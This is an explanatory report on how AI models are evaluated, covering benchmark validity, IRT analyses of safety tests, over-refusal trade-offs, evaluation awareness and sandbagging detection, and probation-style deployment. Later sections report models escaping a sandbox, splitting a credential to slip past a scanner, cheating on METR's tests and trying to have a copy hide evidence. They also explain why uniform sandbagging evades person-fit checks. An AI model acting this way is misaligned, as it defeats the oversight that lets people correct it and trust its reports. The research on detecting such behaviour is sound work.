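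In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske pointed out that two tests can agree because they use the same method. They proposed measuring several constructs with several methods each and comparing all the correlations. Suppose an evaluator tests both refusal and reasoning, each with multiple-choice questions and with free answers that another model marks. If the two refusal tests correlate at 0.7 and the two multiple-choice tests at 0.2, the scores mostly reflect the constructs. If those correlations are reversed, the scores mostly reflect how well models handle the format.

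In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this reasoning to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety. They labelled each benchmark with the concept it is meant to measure, dropped eight that were saturated or had formatting problems, and compared the model rankings from the remaining 48. TecnoAndroid reported that the paper was one of two with Stanford researchers due at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026.

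Capability benchmarks showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked models similarly, but a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark often agreed just as closely. This is the positive manifold again, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability.

Many safety benchmarks did not even converge. Benchmarks of refusal, bias, and unsafe-content detection often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. That doesn't prove they are badly made. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up five signs, such as heart rate and breathing, and is useful whether or not the signs correlate. But someone who reads that a model did well on "bias" needs to know which benchmark was used.

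When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate, a shared scoring format had twice the weight of a shared concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, the effect of a shared concept disappeared. Similarly, the gender and race versions of one bias benchmark agreed better than two different benchmarks of gender bias did. The main findings held separately for models released before and after October 2024.

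### Safety scores that follow reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark of social bias. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that relies on a stereotype will pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on the bias benchmark BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The correlations differed by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so a company could report progress on bias when its model had only improved at reasoning.

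*BenchMIRT*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, September 2026), reached the same conclusion about BBQ with a different method. It used a multidimensional version of IRT, which gives each model several abilities and estimates how strongly each question depends on each of them. The data covered 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on reasoning and ten on safety. Without using these labels, the analysis found two main dimensions that matched safety and general reasoning, and it found them again when repeated. BBQ depended far more on reasoning than on safety. Burnell and colleagues' 2023 factor analysis had also grouped BBQ with reasoning, so three teams using different methods now agree.

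WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone misuse a biological agent or break into a computer. Ai2 found that models with stronger reasoning got lower safety scores on it, because the scoring counts a refusal or a wrong answer as safe. If each question has four options, a model that guesses every answer gets 25% right, for a safety score of 75%. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest gets 85% right, for a safety score of 15%.

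A low score on WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, suggests that a model is less dangerous, since it can't pass on knowledge it lacks. But the score does not distinguish ignorance from restraint. If an evaluator averages WMDP with refusal benchmarks, a weak model gets a better safety score because it knows less, and making it more capable will lower that score even if its conduct has not changed.

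### Refusing too much and too little

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. The UK AI Security Institute, where two of the four researchers work, published the study in August 2026. The researchers fitted a separate two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark, giving each AI model eight ability estimates, and then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data.

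One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The one-factor model fitted the data badly. The researchers chose three factors, though some of their criteria favoured two, and they consider it firmly established only that at least two are needed. The table shows which benchmarks belong to each factor.

| Factor | Benchmark | What it rewards | Scoring method |
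|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness | SORRY-Bench | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness | AHB | refusing harmful requests | language model |
| Refusal strictness (reversed) | OR-Bench-Hard | answering harmless requests | language model |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | truthful answers | similarity to reference answers |
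| Truthfulness | Do-Not-Answer | refusing harmful requests | classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench | refusing harmful requests | search for set phrases |
| Contextual harm | Health-ORSC | handling harm that depends on context | search for set phrases |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so running both adds little information. Both had correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in their own data.

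A simple average of safety benchmark scores hides whether a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test refusal of harmful requests, and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, for an average of 67%. A model that answers everything averages 33%. Neither model can tell the two kinds of request apart, but the first looks twice as safe because the average includes two tests of refusal and one of over-refusal.

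The correlation of −0.7 means that differences in strictness account for only about half of the variation in over-refusal, so a model could still do well on both.

The names of the factors are less well supported than the trade-off. AdvBench is meant to measure the same thing as HarmBench, yet it groups with Health-ORSC, and these are the only two benchmarks scored by a program that searches for set phrases. All four benchmarks on the strictness factor use a language model as the judge. Given Desai and colleagues' result about scoring formats, the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect how its two benchmarks are scored. Scoring all eight sets of answers with both methods, following Campbell and Fiske's design, would settle this by showing whether AdvBench changes groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the names as summaries, not validated constructs.

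### Is refusal one ability?

The other Stanford paper, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict this. It concludes that safety is mainly one-dimensional, meaning a model that refuses one kind of harmful request generally refuses the others.

They used MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts, each in ten languages. The test-takers were 61 configurations of 16 models, most of which differ only in how randomly the software picks its words. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, which produced 1.9 million answers. To find out why models fail in some languages, the researchers extended the IRT formula:

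P(safe answer) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the language's general difficulty, and α is the prompt's discrimination. τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond β and γ. τ measures differential item functioning, with languages in place of groups of test-takers.

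Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, although earlier work suggested that models are least safe in languages with little training text. The 22 included all 16 configurations from the Grok family, which gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the request explains little of this, since it appeared in only 2.2% of the Grok answers the researchers checked. The pattern also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset.

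Some prompts were still unusually hard in particular languages, most often in Javanese and Swahili. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but the researchers found six serious mistranslations among the extreme cases. One turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", which is safe to answer. The English originals have problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 prompts as harmless or mostly harmless. One of these asks how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card, and a model that refuses to help is scored as safe.

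The evidence for one dimension is strong in MultiJail, where the largest factor was 7.4 times the size of the next. In the second dataset it was only 3.3 times as large, just above the researchers' threshold of 3. The 61 configurations are also far from independent.

Zhang and colleagues' finding of a single dimension in MultiJail is compatible with the three factors, because MultiJail contains no tests of over-refusal or truthfulness. That dimension is probably what Fonseca Rivera's team calls refusal strictness.

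Even refusal may involve more than one ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four datasets in HELM Safety, a public collection of safety tests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, too high to distinguish the AI models. The fourth, HarmBench, had results for 81 AI models on 398 requests. The researchers hid a fifth of these results and predicted them with statistical models. The best statistical model with a single ability gave the hidden results a typical probability of 72%. One with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text raised this to 77%.

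Refusing copyright requests may well be a separate ability, since a developer might train a model to withhold phishing emails without training it to withhold song lyrics. Ai2 also found that HarmBench's requests for things like lyrics had much less to do with safety than the rest. Copyright requests make up 100 items, a quarter of HarmBench, so an evaluator interested in dangerous requests should report them separately.

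### Shorter safety tests

Safety evaluators can use adaptive tests, as capability evaluators do, but safety tests have more items that nearly every model passes. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers to more than 95% of the requests in Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. The IRT estimates for those 67 ranged from about 1.2 to 6.1, which the paper presents as extra resolution among the safest models.

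Part of this resolution comes from the choice of scale. On 1,000 requests, a score of 0.957 means 43 unsafe answers and a score of 0.999 means one. Counting the failures shows that difference without IRT, and estimates so far out on the scale depend on only a few answers.

The evidence that adaptive selection reduces the number of items needed is more convincing. On every benchmark where a correlation above 0.90 with the full ranking of models was attainable, adaptive selection reached it with at most a fifth of the items. The largest saving was on AIR-Bench 2024, where it needed about 0.1% of the items. Giving every model the same fixed selection of items saved nearly as much.

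Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report similar savings. About ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than ten random items, and ranked the models almost as the full benchmarks did (0.92 to 0.94). The advantage shrinks as tests get longer. With 50 items, random selection estimated scores at least as accurately on five of the eight benchmarks.

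They also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each factor. The error was 24% lower than with random items for refusal strictness, 15% lower for truthfulness and only 3% lower for contextual harm.

Reversing OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging all eight benchmarks let 25 random items reproduce the models' ranking at 0.82 instead of 0.65. No method of selecting items raised the figure for the original average by as much. But the reversed average rewards models for refusing harmless requests, so evaluators should not read a high value as a good result.

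These tests depend on estimates of each item's discrimination, which are unstable with fewer than 200 models. If all the stricter models pass an item and all the others fail it, the fitting program can always improve the fit by making the item's curve steeper, so the estimate grows without limit.

To measure how much of the items' apparent discrimination was due to chance, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted the items separately in each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of it remained in the other. On AdvBench 28% remained, and on HarmBench 38%. Adding priors that made extreme values less plausible raised these figures to 68% and 76%. The correction adds no running cost, but about a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination is still due to chance.

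A short test also needs a new calibration in each language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that item difficulty carries over fairly well in translated benchmarks but item discrimination does not. Even difficulty shifted significantly for a third to a half of the items. Adaptive tests choose items largely by discrimination, so a test that is efficient in English may be inefficient in Thai.

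### Faking by people

All these analyses treat a model's answers as a sample of its ordinary behaviour. A safety test is meant to measure typical performance, not maximum performance, so the measurement is not valid if the model recognises the test and becomes more careful.

Employers have this problem with personality questionnaires, since an applicant who wants the job has a reason to claim to be punctual and calm. Psychologists can estimate the average exaggeration by comparing applicants with people who have nothing to gain. To find individual fakers, they add statements that almost nobody can honestly agree with, such as "I have never been late for anything". But a few people really are that punctual, so the check also flags some honest applicants.

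People sometimes have a reason to do badly on a test. Suppose someone claiming compensation for memory loss looks at 50 pictures, and a psychologist then shows pairs of pictures and asks which one of each pair was in the set. A person with no memory of the pictures would guess and get about 25 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is about 0.3%, so such a score suggests that the person recognised many of the pictures and chose the wrong ones. An evaluator can do the same calculation for a model that scores far below chance on a multiple-choice test, but a score at or above chance doesn't show whether the model did badly on purpose.

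In AI research, sandbagging usually means deliberately performing below one's ability. The term also covers behaving more cautiously in a safety test than elsewhere, which is closer to what the job applicant does.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Its effect on a safety score depends on how often the model recognises tests and on how much it then changes its behaviour. Let h be the share of test requests that the model takes for a test, and f the share of ordinary requests that it mistakes for one. It refuses a share q of harmful requests when it thinks it is in a test and a share p otherwise. If the requests are otherwise alike, then

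refusal rate in tests − refusal rate in ordinary use = (h − f)(q − p)

If a model recognises 80% of tests (h = 0.8) and mistakes 10% of harmful requests in ordinary use for tests (f = 0.1), its refusal rate can differ between the two. A model that refuses 95% of harmful requests when it thinks it is being tested (q = 0.95) and 70% when it doesn't (p = 0.70) will refuse 90% in the test but only 72.5% in ordinary use. Recognition would do no harm if the model behaved the same whether or not it thought it was being tested (q = p). There would also be no gap if the model called every request a test, because h and f would both be 1. A report that a model recognises 80% of tests is therefore hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate and some measure of how its behaviour changes.

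Salecha and colleagues measured both whether models recognised a test and whether their behaviour changed, but they used personality questionnaires. The models usually recognised a questionnaire, and GPT-4 described itself more flatteringly when the researchers told it what it was taking. The second finding matters more because the researchers changed only what the model was told. However, the models date from 2024, and a model that describes itself differently may not handle dangerous requests differently. The same design would work for a safety benchmark. Researchers would give a model the same requests twice, telling it only once that they are a test, and compare the refusals.

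This comparison measures the effect of telling a model that it is being tested. A model that has already recognised the benchmark on its own may behave the same whether or not it is told, and the evaluator would then wrongly conclude that awareness of the test makes no difference.

### Improbable patterns of answers

Evaluators can also look for signs of faking in the answers themselves. Person-fit statistics, which test developers use to find cheating and careless answering, measure how improbable a test-taker's pattern of answers is, given its estimated ability. The usual one starts from the logarithm of the pattern's probability:

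l = Σ[x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)]

For each item, x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and P is the probability of a pass according to the IRT model. The statistic, called l_z, is l minus its expected value, divided by the standard deviation of l. A clearly negative value means the pattern of passes and failures is less likely than expected under the IRT model.

Suppose a test has ten easy items, which a model of a certain ability passes 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which it passes 10% of the time. All items discriminate equally, so the three results below give the same ability estimate.

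| Easy items passed | Hard items passed | Total | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | −4.5 |

A model passes an item on a safety test by refusing a harmful request. An item is easy if almost every model refuses it and hard if many models comply.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models that they had instructed to sandbag. They told each model in a prompt that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to all 196 HarmBench requests (uniform), in others only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest (targeted), and in others only when a certain phrase appeared (triggered). The researchers flagged every run with an l_z of −0.87 or lower, a threshold that gave a 10% false-alarm rate on 171 ordinary models.

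| Sandbagging | Runs flagged by person-fit | Change in estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 28 of 31 (90%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| Triggered | 29 of 30 (97%) | +0.24 to +0.35 |
| Uniform | 11 of 31 (35%) | +1.69 (median) |

Targeted sandbagging stands out because the model suddenly refuses hard requests of one kind while still complying with easier requests of other kinds. The check caught at least 80% of the targeted and triggered runs with each wording of the instruction. The lowest rate, 8 of 10 runs, has a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%.

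A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models sandbag selectively and the check catches 93% of them. It will flag about 14 models, and nine or ten of those flags will be false alarms. Contamination or unusual training can also produce an odd pattern, so a flag is a reason to examine the model further but not evidence of intent.

### Why uniform sandbagging escapes

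A model that becomes more cautious about everything looks like a different, stricter model. Suppose the instruction adds d to the model's ability on every item. The chance of a refusal changes from σ(a(θ − b)) to σ(a(θ + d − b)), which is exactly the chance for an honest model whose ability is θ + d. The evaluator, who estimates ability from the same answers, gets θ + d and finds nothing improbable, and adding more items would not help. A job applicant who exaggerates every virtue equally is hard to detect for the same reason, because her answers match those of a more virtuous person.

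The evaluator needs information from outside the test to detect this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared each model's ability on a 40-item test with an earlier estimate for the same model. The comparison detected 84% of the uniform runs, and the two checks together detected 94 to 97% of each type of sandbagging.

But a new model has no earlier estimate to compare against. If a model was already more cautious than usual during the earlier test, the two results will agree. A developer may also have made the model stricter between the tests for good reasons, and this would look the same as a model being more cautious because it is being tested.

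Comparing answers with past ones is more useful for checking whether an online service still provides the model it claims to. The researchers collected 16 services' answers to 500 selected items and compared them with stored answers. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. They did not separate two services that appeared to run the same model under different names.

### Prompted and learned sandbagging

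The detection rates come from models following an instruction to be as cautious as possible, and a tendency learned in training may look different. The instruction produced a large, rather crude change all at once, whereas training can produce smaller changes that vary from topic to topic. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that prompted cases might be easier to catch, and that their experiments do not show that the checks would work on a model trained to evade them.

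All the instructed models also became more cautious. The researchers did not test models that hide a dangerous ability by giving wrong answers, which is the worry with a test like WMDP. Person-fit could also be applied to those models, but its detection rate might be quite different.

The 171 ordinary models, whose answers set the threshold for a false alarm, may also have answered differently than they would in ordinary use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not instruct them to sandbag, but HarmBench has been public since 2024. If many of the models recognised it and became stricter, the IRT model learned that stricter behaviour as the norm, and a new model that does the same will fit it well.

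## Assessing AI systems as employers assess staff

Employers also have to judge people who know they are being assessed. They begin with a job analysis, which lists the job's tasks and the skills those tasks need. Applicants then take tests, answer interview questions and sometimes do a sample of the work. Employers still can't be sure of the people they hire, so new staff often start on probation, with limited authority and close supervision. Their managers continue to appraise them afterwards.

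### What selection tools predict in people

Personnel psychologists judge a selection tool by its predictive validity, here the correlation between people's scores and ratings of their job performance. The standard figures came from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter until *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) revised them. Validity also varies between workplaces, and in about one in ten it falls below the value in the last column.

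| Tool | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same planned questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample (doing part of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

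A validity of 0.42 means that interview scores account for about 18% of the variation in performance. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, the higher-scoring of two applicants will be the better worker about 64% of the time. If an employer hires the top-scoring fifth, about 74% of them will do better than the average applicant, compared with 50% if it hired at random. That is a large gain for a company that hires hundreds of people, but how well any one of them will do remains very uncertain.

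Employers reduce the doubt by combining tools. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a validity of 0.61 for a weighted mix of six tools. Leaving out the cognitive ability test lowers it only to 0.56.

Most of the disagreement about these figures concerns people whom the employer never hired. Nobody can rate their work, and the people who were good enough to be hired have a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation. Psychologists correct for this with a formula:

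r′ = rk ÷ √(1 − r² + r²k²)

Here r is the correlation in the group studied, r′ is the correlation in another group, and k is how widely scores vary in the other group relative to the group studied. Suppose a test correlates at 0.25 with performance among staff. If staff scores vary 70% as much as applicants' scores, k is 1 ÷ 0.7 and the corrected correlation for applicants, r′, is 0.35. If they vary 90% as much, r′ is 0.28.

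About 80% of the studies tested people already in the job, whom the employer had usually chosen by other means. Sackett and colleagues argue that the range of these people's scores is hardly restricted, and that earlier reviewers inflated the results by applying large corrections taken from studies of applicants. Critics reply that older reviews found similar validities in studies of employees and of applicants, and that making no correction is also an assumption. The dispute is unresolved, but the case for a high figure has weakened for cognitive ability tests. A review of 113 studies from this century put their validity at 0.23 after corrections.

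The formula also applies when a company chooses an AI model. If a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with usefulness across all models, the correlation falls to about 0.4 on a shortlist of leading models whose scores vary only a third as much.

### GDPval: a job analysis and a work sample

Most of the tools at the top of the table are specific to one job. Sackett and colleagues conclude that sampling the work predicts performance better, on average, than measuring general attributes thought to matter for it. This counts only modestly against Wang and colleagues' plan to test constructs instead of tasks, because work samples score only 0.02 higher than ability tests in the 2022 figures.

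*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's work sample, which is based on something close to a job analysis. OpenAI used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks, to choose 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a finished product. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Other experts in the occupation compare the model's product with the professional's, with neither labelled.

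At launch, the experts judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products to be as good as the professional's or better. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score by February 2026 was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. Artificial Analysis, which has run newer models on the tasks, ranked Claude Opus 4.8 first in June 2026. But its ratings come from an AI judge that compares models only with one another, so they can't be converted into a success rate against people.

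The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and the comparison was not always blind, because Grok sometimes named itself in its work. The tasks' limited scope is a larger problem. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, so up to 40% could be non-digital. GDPval also excludes work that depends on talking to people, on unwritten knowledge or on a company's own software. Each task comes with all the information needed to do it, and models did worse when the researchers supplied less. A score of 74% therefore measures performance only on work that someone has already specified in a clear written brief.

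### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished projects, most from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans and music arrangements. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 29 hours. Three evaluators compare the model's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

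The best score on the benchmark was 2.5% when it came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 raised it to 15.8% in July 2026. By 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised it to 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 followed with 21.3%, about one project more than GPT-6 Astra's 20.8%.

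Test conditions improved along with the models. The first models had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. By July, models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. Better conditions alone probably don't explain the rise in scores, because Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first models and still scored only about 4%.

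Scale AI, which runs the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety, reports that evaluators agreed in 94.4% of cases. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly all the early work was unacceptable. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Agreement will be a better test of the evaluators now that they accept two in five of the best model's projects.

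Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. The center had adjusted the judge to match people's verdicts on earlier models, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and look around, and AI agents are still weak at using such software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order.

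The choice of work sample also changes which model looks best. On the 50 tax assignments in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first but passed only 10.8% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which covers workflows from 55 sub-industries, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9%. Both companies sell data to AI developers. The tests have different pass marks, so the percentages aren't comparable, but an accountancy firm would still learn more from the tax assignments than from a model's high ranking on freelance projects.

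### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group, expresses a model's results on software tasks as a length of time. For each task it measures or estimates t, the time a skilled person needs. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

P is the probability that the model succeeds, and β is how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This is the IRT formula, except that an item's difficulty comes from the time people need for it rather than from how other models did on it.

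Suppose a model has a time horizon of 12 hours and β is 0.7. It will complete 67% of six-hour tasks, but an employer who wants 80% success can give it only tasks of up to about three hours. These hours measure how long a person would take to do the task, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of about 12 hours, the latest result within the range that METR's tasks can measure well. In May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements of longer time horizons are unreliable.

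METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same basic setup. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends on how METR scores these cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
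|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the five tasks are left out and 80% if cheating counts as success. The lowest figure is too low if the model could have solved some of the five honestly. Leaving them out is fair only if the model cheats as often on tasks it can solve as on tasks it can't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving them out removes mostly tasks it would have failed and makes the model look better than it is. In METR's case, leaving out such tasks also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

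METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. For an employer, it makes the most sense to count cheating as failure, because a client who ordered working software has no use for a program that only passes the tests. Although cheating reveals little about a model's skill, it is evidence of how the model might behave at work, as it would be for an applicant who stole the answer sheet.

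OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions.

Time horizons may not work outside software. On the Remote Labor Index, models' success did not fall as projects took people longer, and if anything rose slightly. A professional can quickly transcribe a piece of music that is still too hard for a model to transcribe. Some digital art would take a person hours, but a model can finish it in minutes. In such cases, the time a person needs is a poor measure of how hard the task is for a model. GPT-4o's ratings of questions in ADeLe might have the same problem.

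### From the sample to the job

Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index comes with a validity study like those behind the figures for people. Such a study would compare models' scores with employers' later ratings of the models' work. It would need many models, because with 25 independent ones, an observed correlation of 0.4 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69, and models from the same developer are not independent.

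The available field evidence is more indirect. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 in two cases, using research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show how an agent could pass a work sample in programming and still not do a researcher's job.

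Commercial software shows a similar gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

This can happen even if the models code as well as their scores suggest. Suppose coding is 36% of the work behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast. The work per release falls to 0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77 of what it was, so the same team can put out 30% more releases. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and find users. Alternatively, some of the extra code may have little value. The figures for activity and releases alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

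Brand and Burnham expect that when models score high on work-sample benchmarks, people will delegate more and spend more time checking, much as programmers now do, rather than lose whole jobs to AI. The coding evidence fits that forecast. A work sample seems to predict how well a model will do similar tasks when someone else defines them and checks the results. An employer who wants to know whether the company's output will rise has to measure that output directly.

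### Credentials and interviews

Examiners often don't test skills that nearly all their human candidates have. The bar exam, which GPT-4 passed, leaves out such skills. A credential still predicts these untested skills in people, because they learn them while qualifying or had them long before.

Although benchmark scores correlate across models, a model's training may have developed the tested skills without developing the untested ones. In GDPval, GPT-5 was among the best models at following instructions and calculating correctly, yet more than half of its PDF files contained stray black squares. Hardly any accountant capable of the calculations would send a client such a file. Nobody could have predicted the fault from the quality of the calculations, but once it had been seen, Patwardhan and colleagues easily corrected it by telling the model to convert its files to images and check them.

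An employer who reads that a model has passed a professional examination should list the other skills the job needs and test those too. This job analysis is more useful for a model than for a person, because it has to include skills that employers normally take for granted in people.

Structured interviews, the best single predictor of job performance in people, transfer less well to models. Interviewers often ask applicants how they handled a past situation, because they will probably behave similarly in the future. A model has no career to describe and may invent one. Asking what it would do in a hypothetical situation relies on self-report, and Contreras found that models' self-descriptions hardly matched how people rated their behaviour. Evaluators can still keep the structure by putting every model in the same simulated situation and scoring its behaviour by rules fixed in advance.

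### Probation

Selection tests mostly measure maximum performance, which is how well people do when they try their hardest. During probation, a manager sees what a new employee does over weeks of ordinary work, while the employee's mistakes can do little harm. The equivalent for a model is to limit its permissions, release it to a few users, record what it does, and widen its access if it behaves well.

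OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. When the company gave it to some of its staff that summer, the model did things that the existing tests had not revealed. In one task it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the project's guidelines asked for results on the public website GitHub. The model was working in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub.

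In another task, a scanner found a login credential in the model's code and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. Each step might have looked harmless to a monitor that checked actions one at a time.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

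This is good evidence that probation can reveal faults that tests miss. The evidence that the faults are gone is weaker, because it comes only from OpenAI, which doesn't report how many sessions the model has completed. If a model completes 1,000 independent sessions without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At a million sessions a day after public release, that would mean up to 3,000 serious incidents daily.

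A model might also behave well because it has noticed the monitoring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about how it was being evaluated, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR is somewhat reassured that OpenAI detected and shared such misconduct. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record is therefore most convincing when the developer has also shown that its monitor catches deliberately planted misconduct.

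A company can grant an AI system some powers and withhold others. OpenAI tightened security in August 2026 because its Astra models might reach a critical level of hacking ability. It reduced standing privileges (permissions that are always in force) and assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A company could likewise let a model that handles its accounts draft payments first, then make small ones, approving each new power on the evidence for that task.

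### Copies, new versions and dismissal

A company that approves a model may immediately start thousands of copies with the same weaknesses, whereas an employee who passes probation is only one person. If 1,000 clerks each receive a certain fraudulent invoice and 1% fall for it, the company pays it about ten times, but 1,000 copies of a model that falls for it might all pay. Employers also rely on colleagues to notice each other's mistakes and report misconduct. A second copy of the model is a poor substitute because it is likely to miss the same mistakes and might help hide misconduct.

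People change slowly enough that last year's appraisal is still useful, but AI systems can change a lot between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 17.9% of the Remote Labor Index projects, and Fable 5.2 completed 41.3%. A version that much more capable can also do more damage with the same permissions, so it needs a new probation even if its predecessor had a perfect record. An old version also needs a new probation after a significant change to its instructions or tools.

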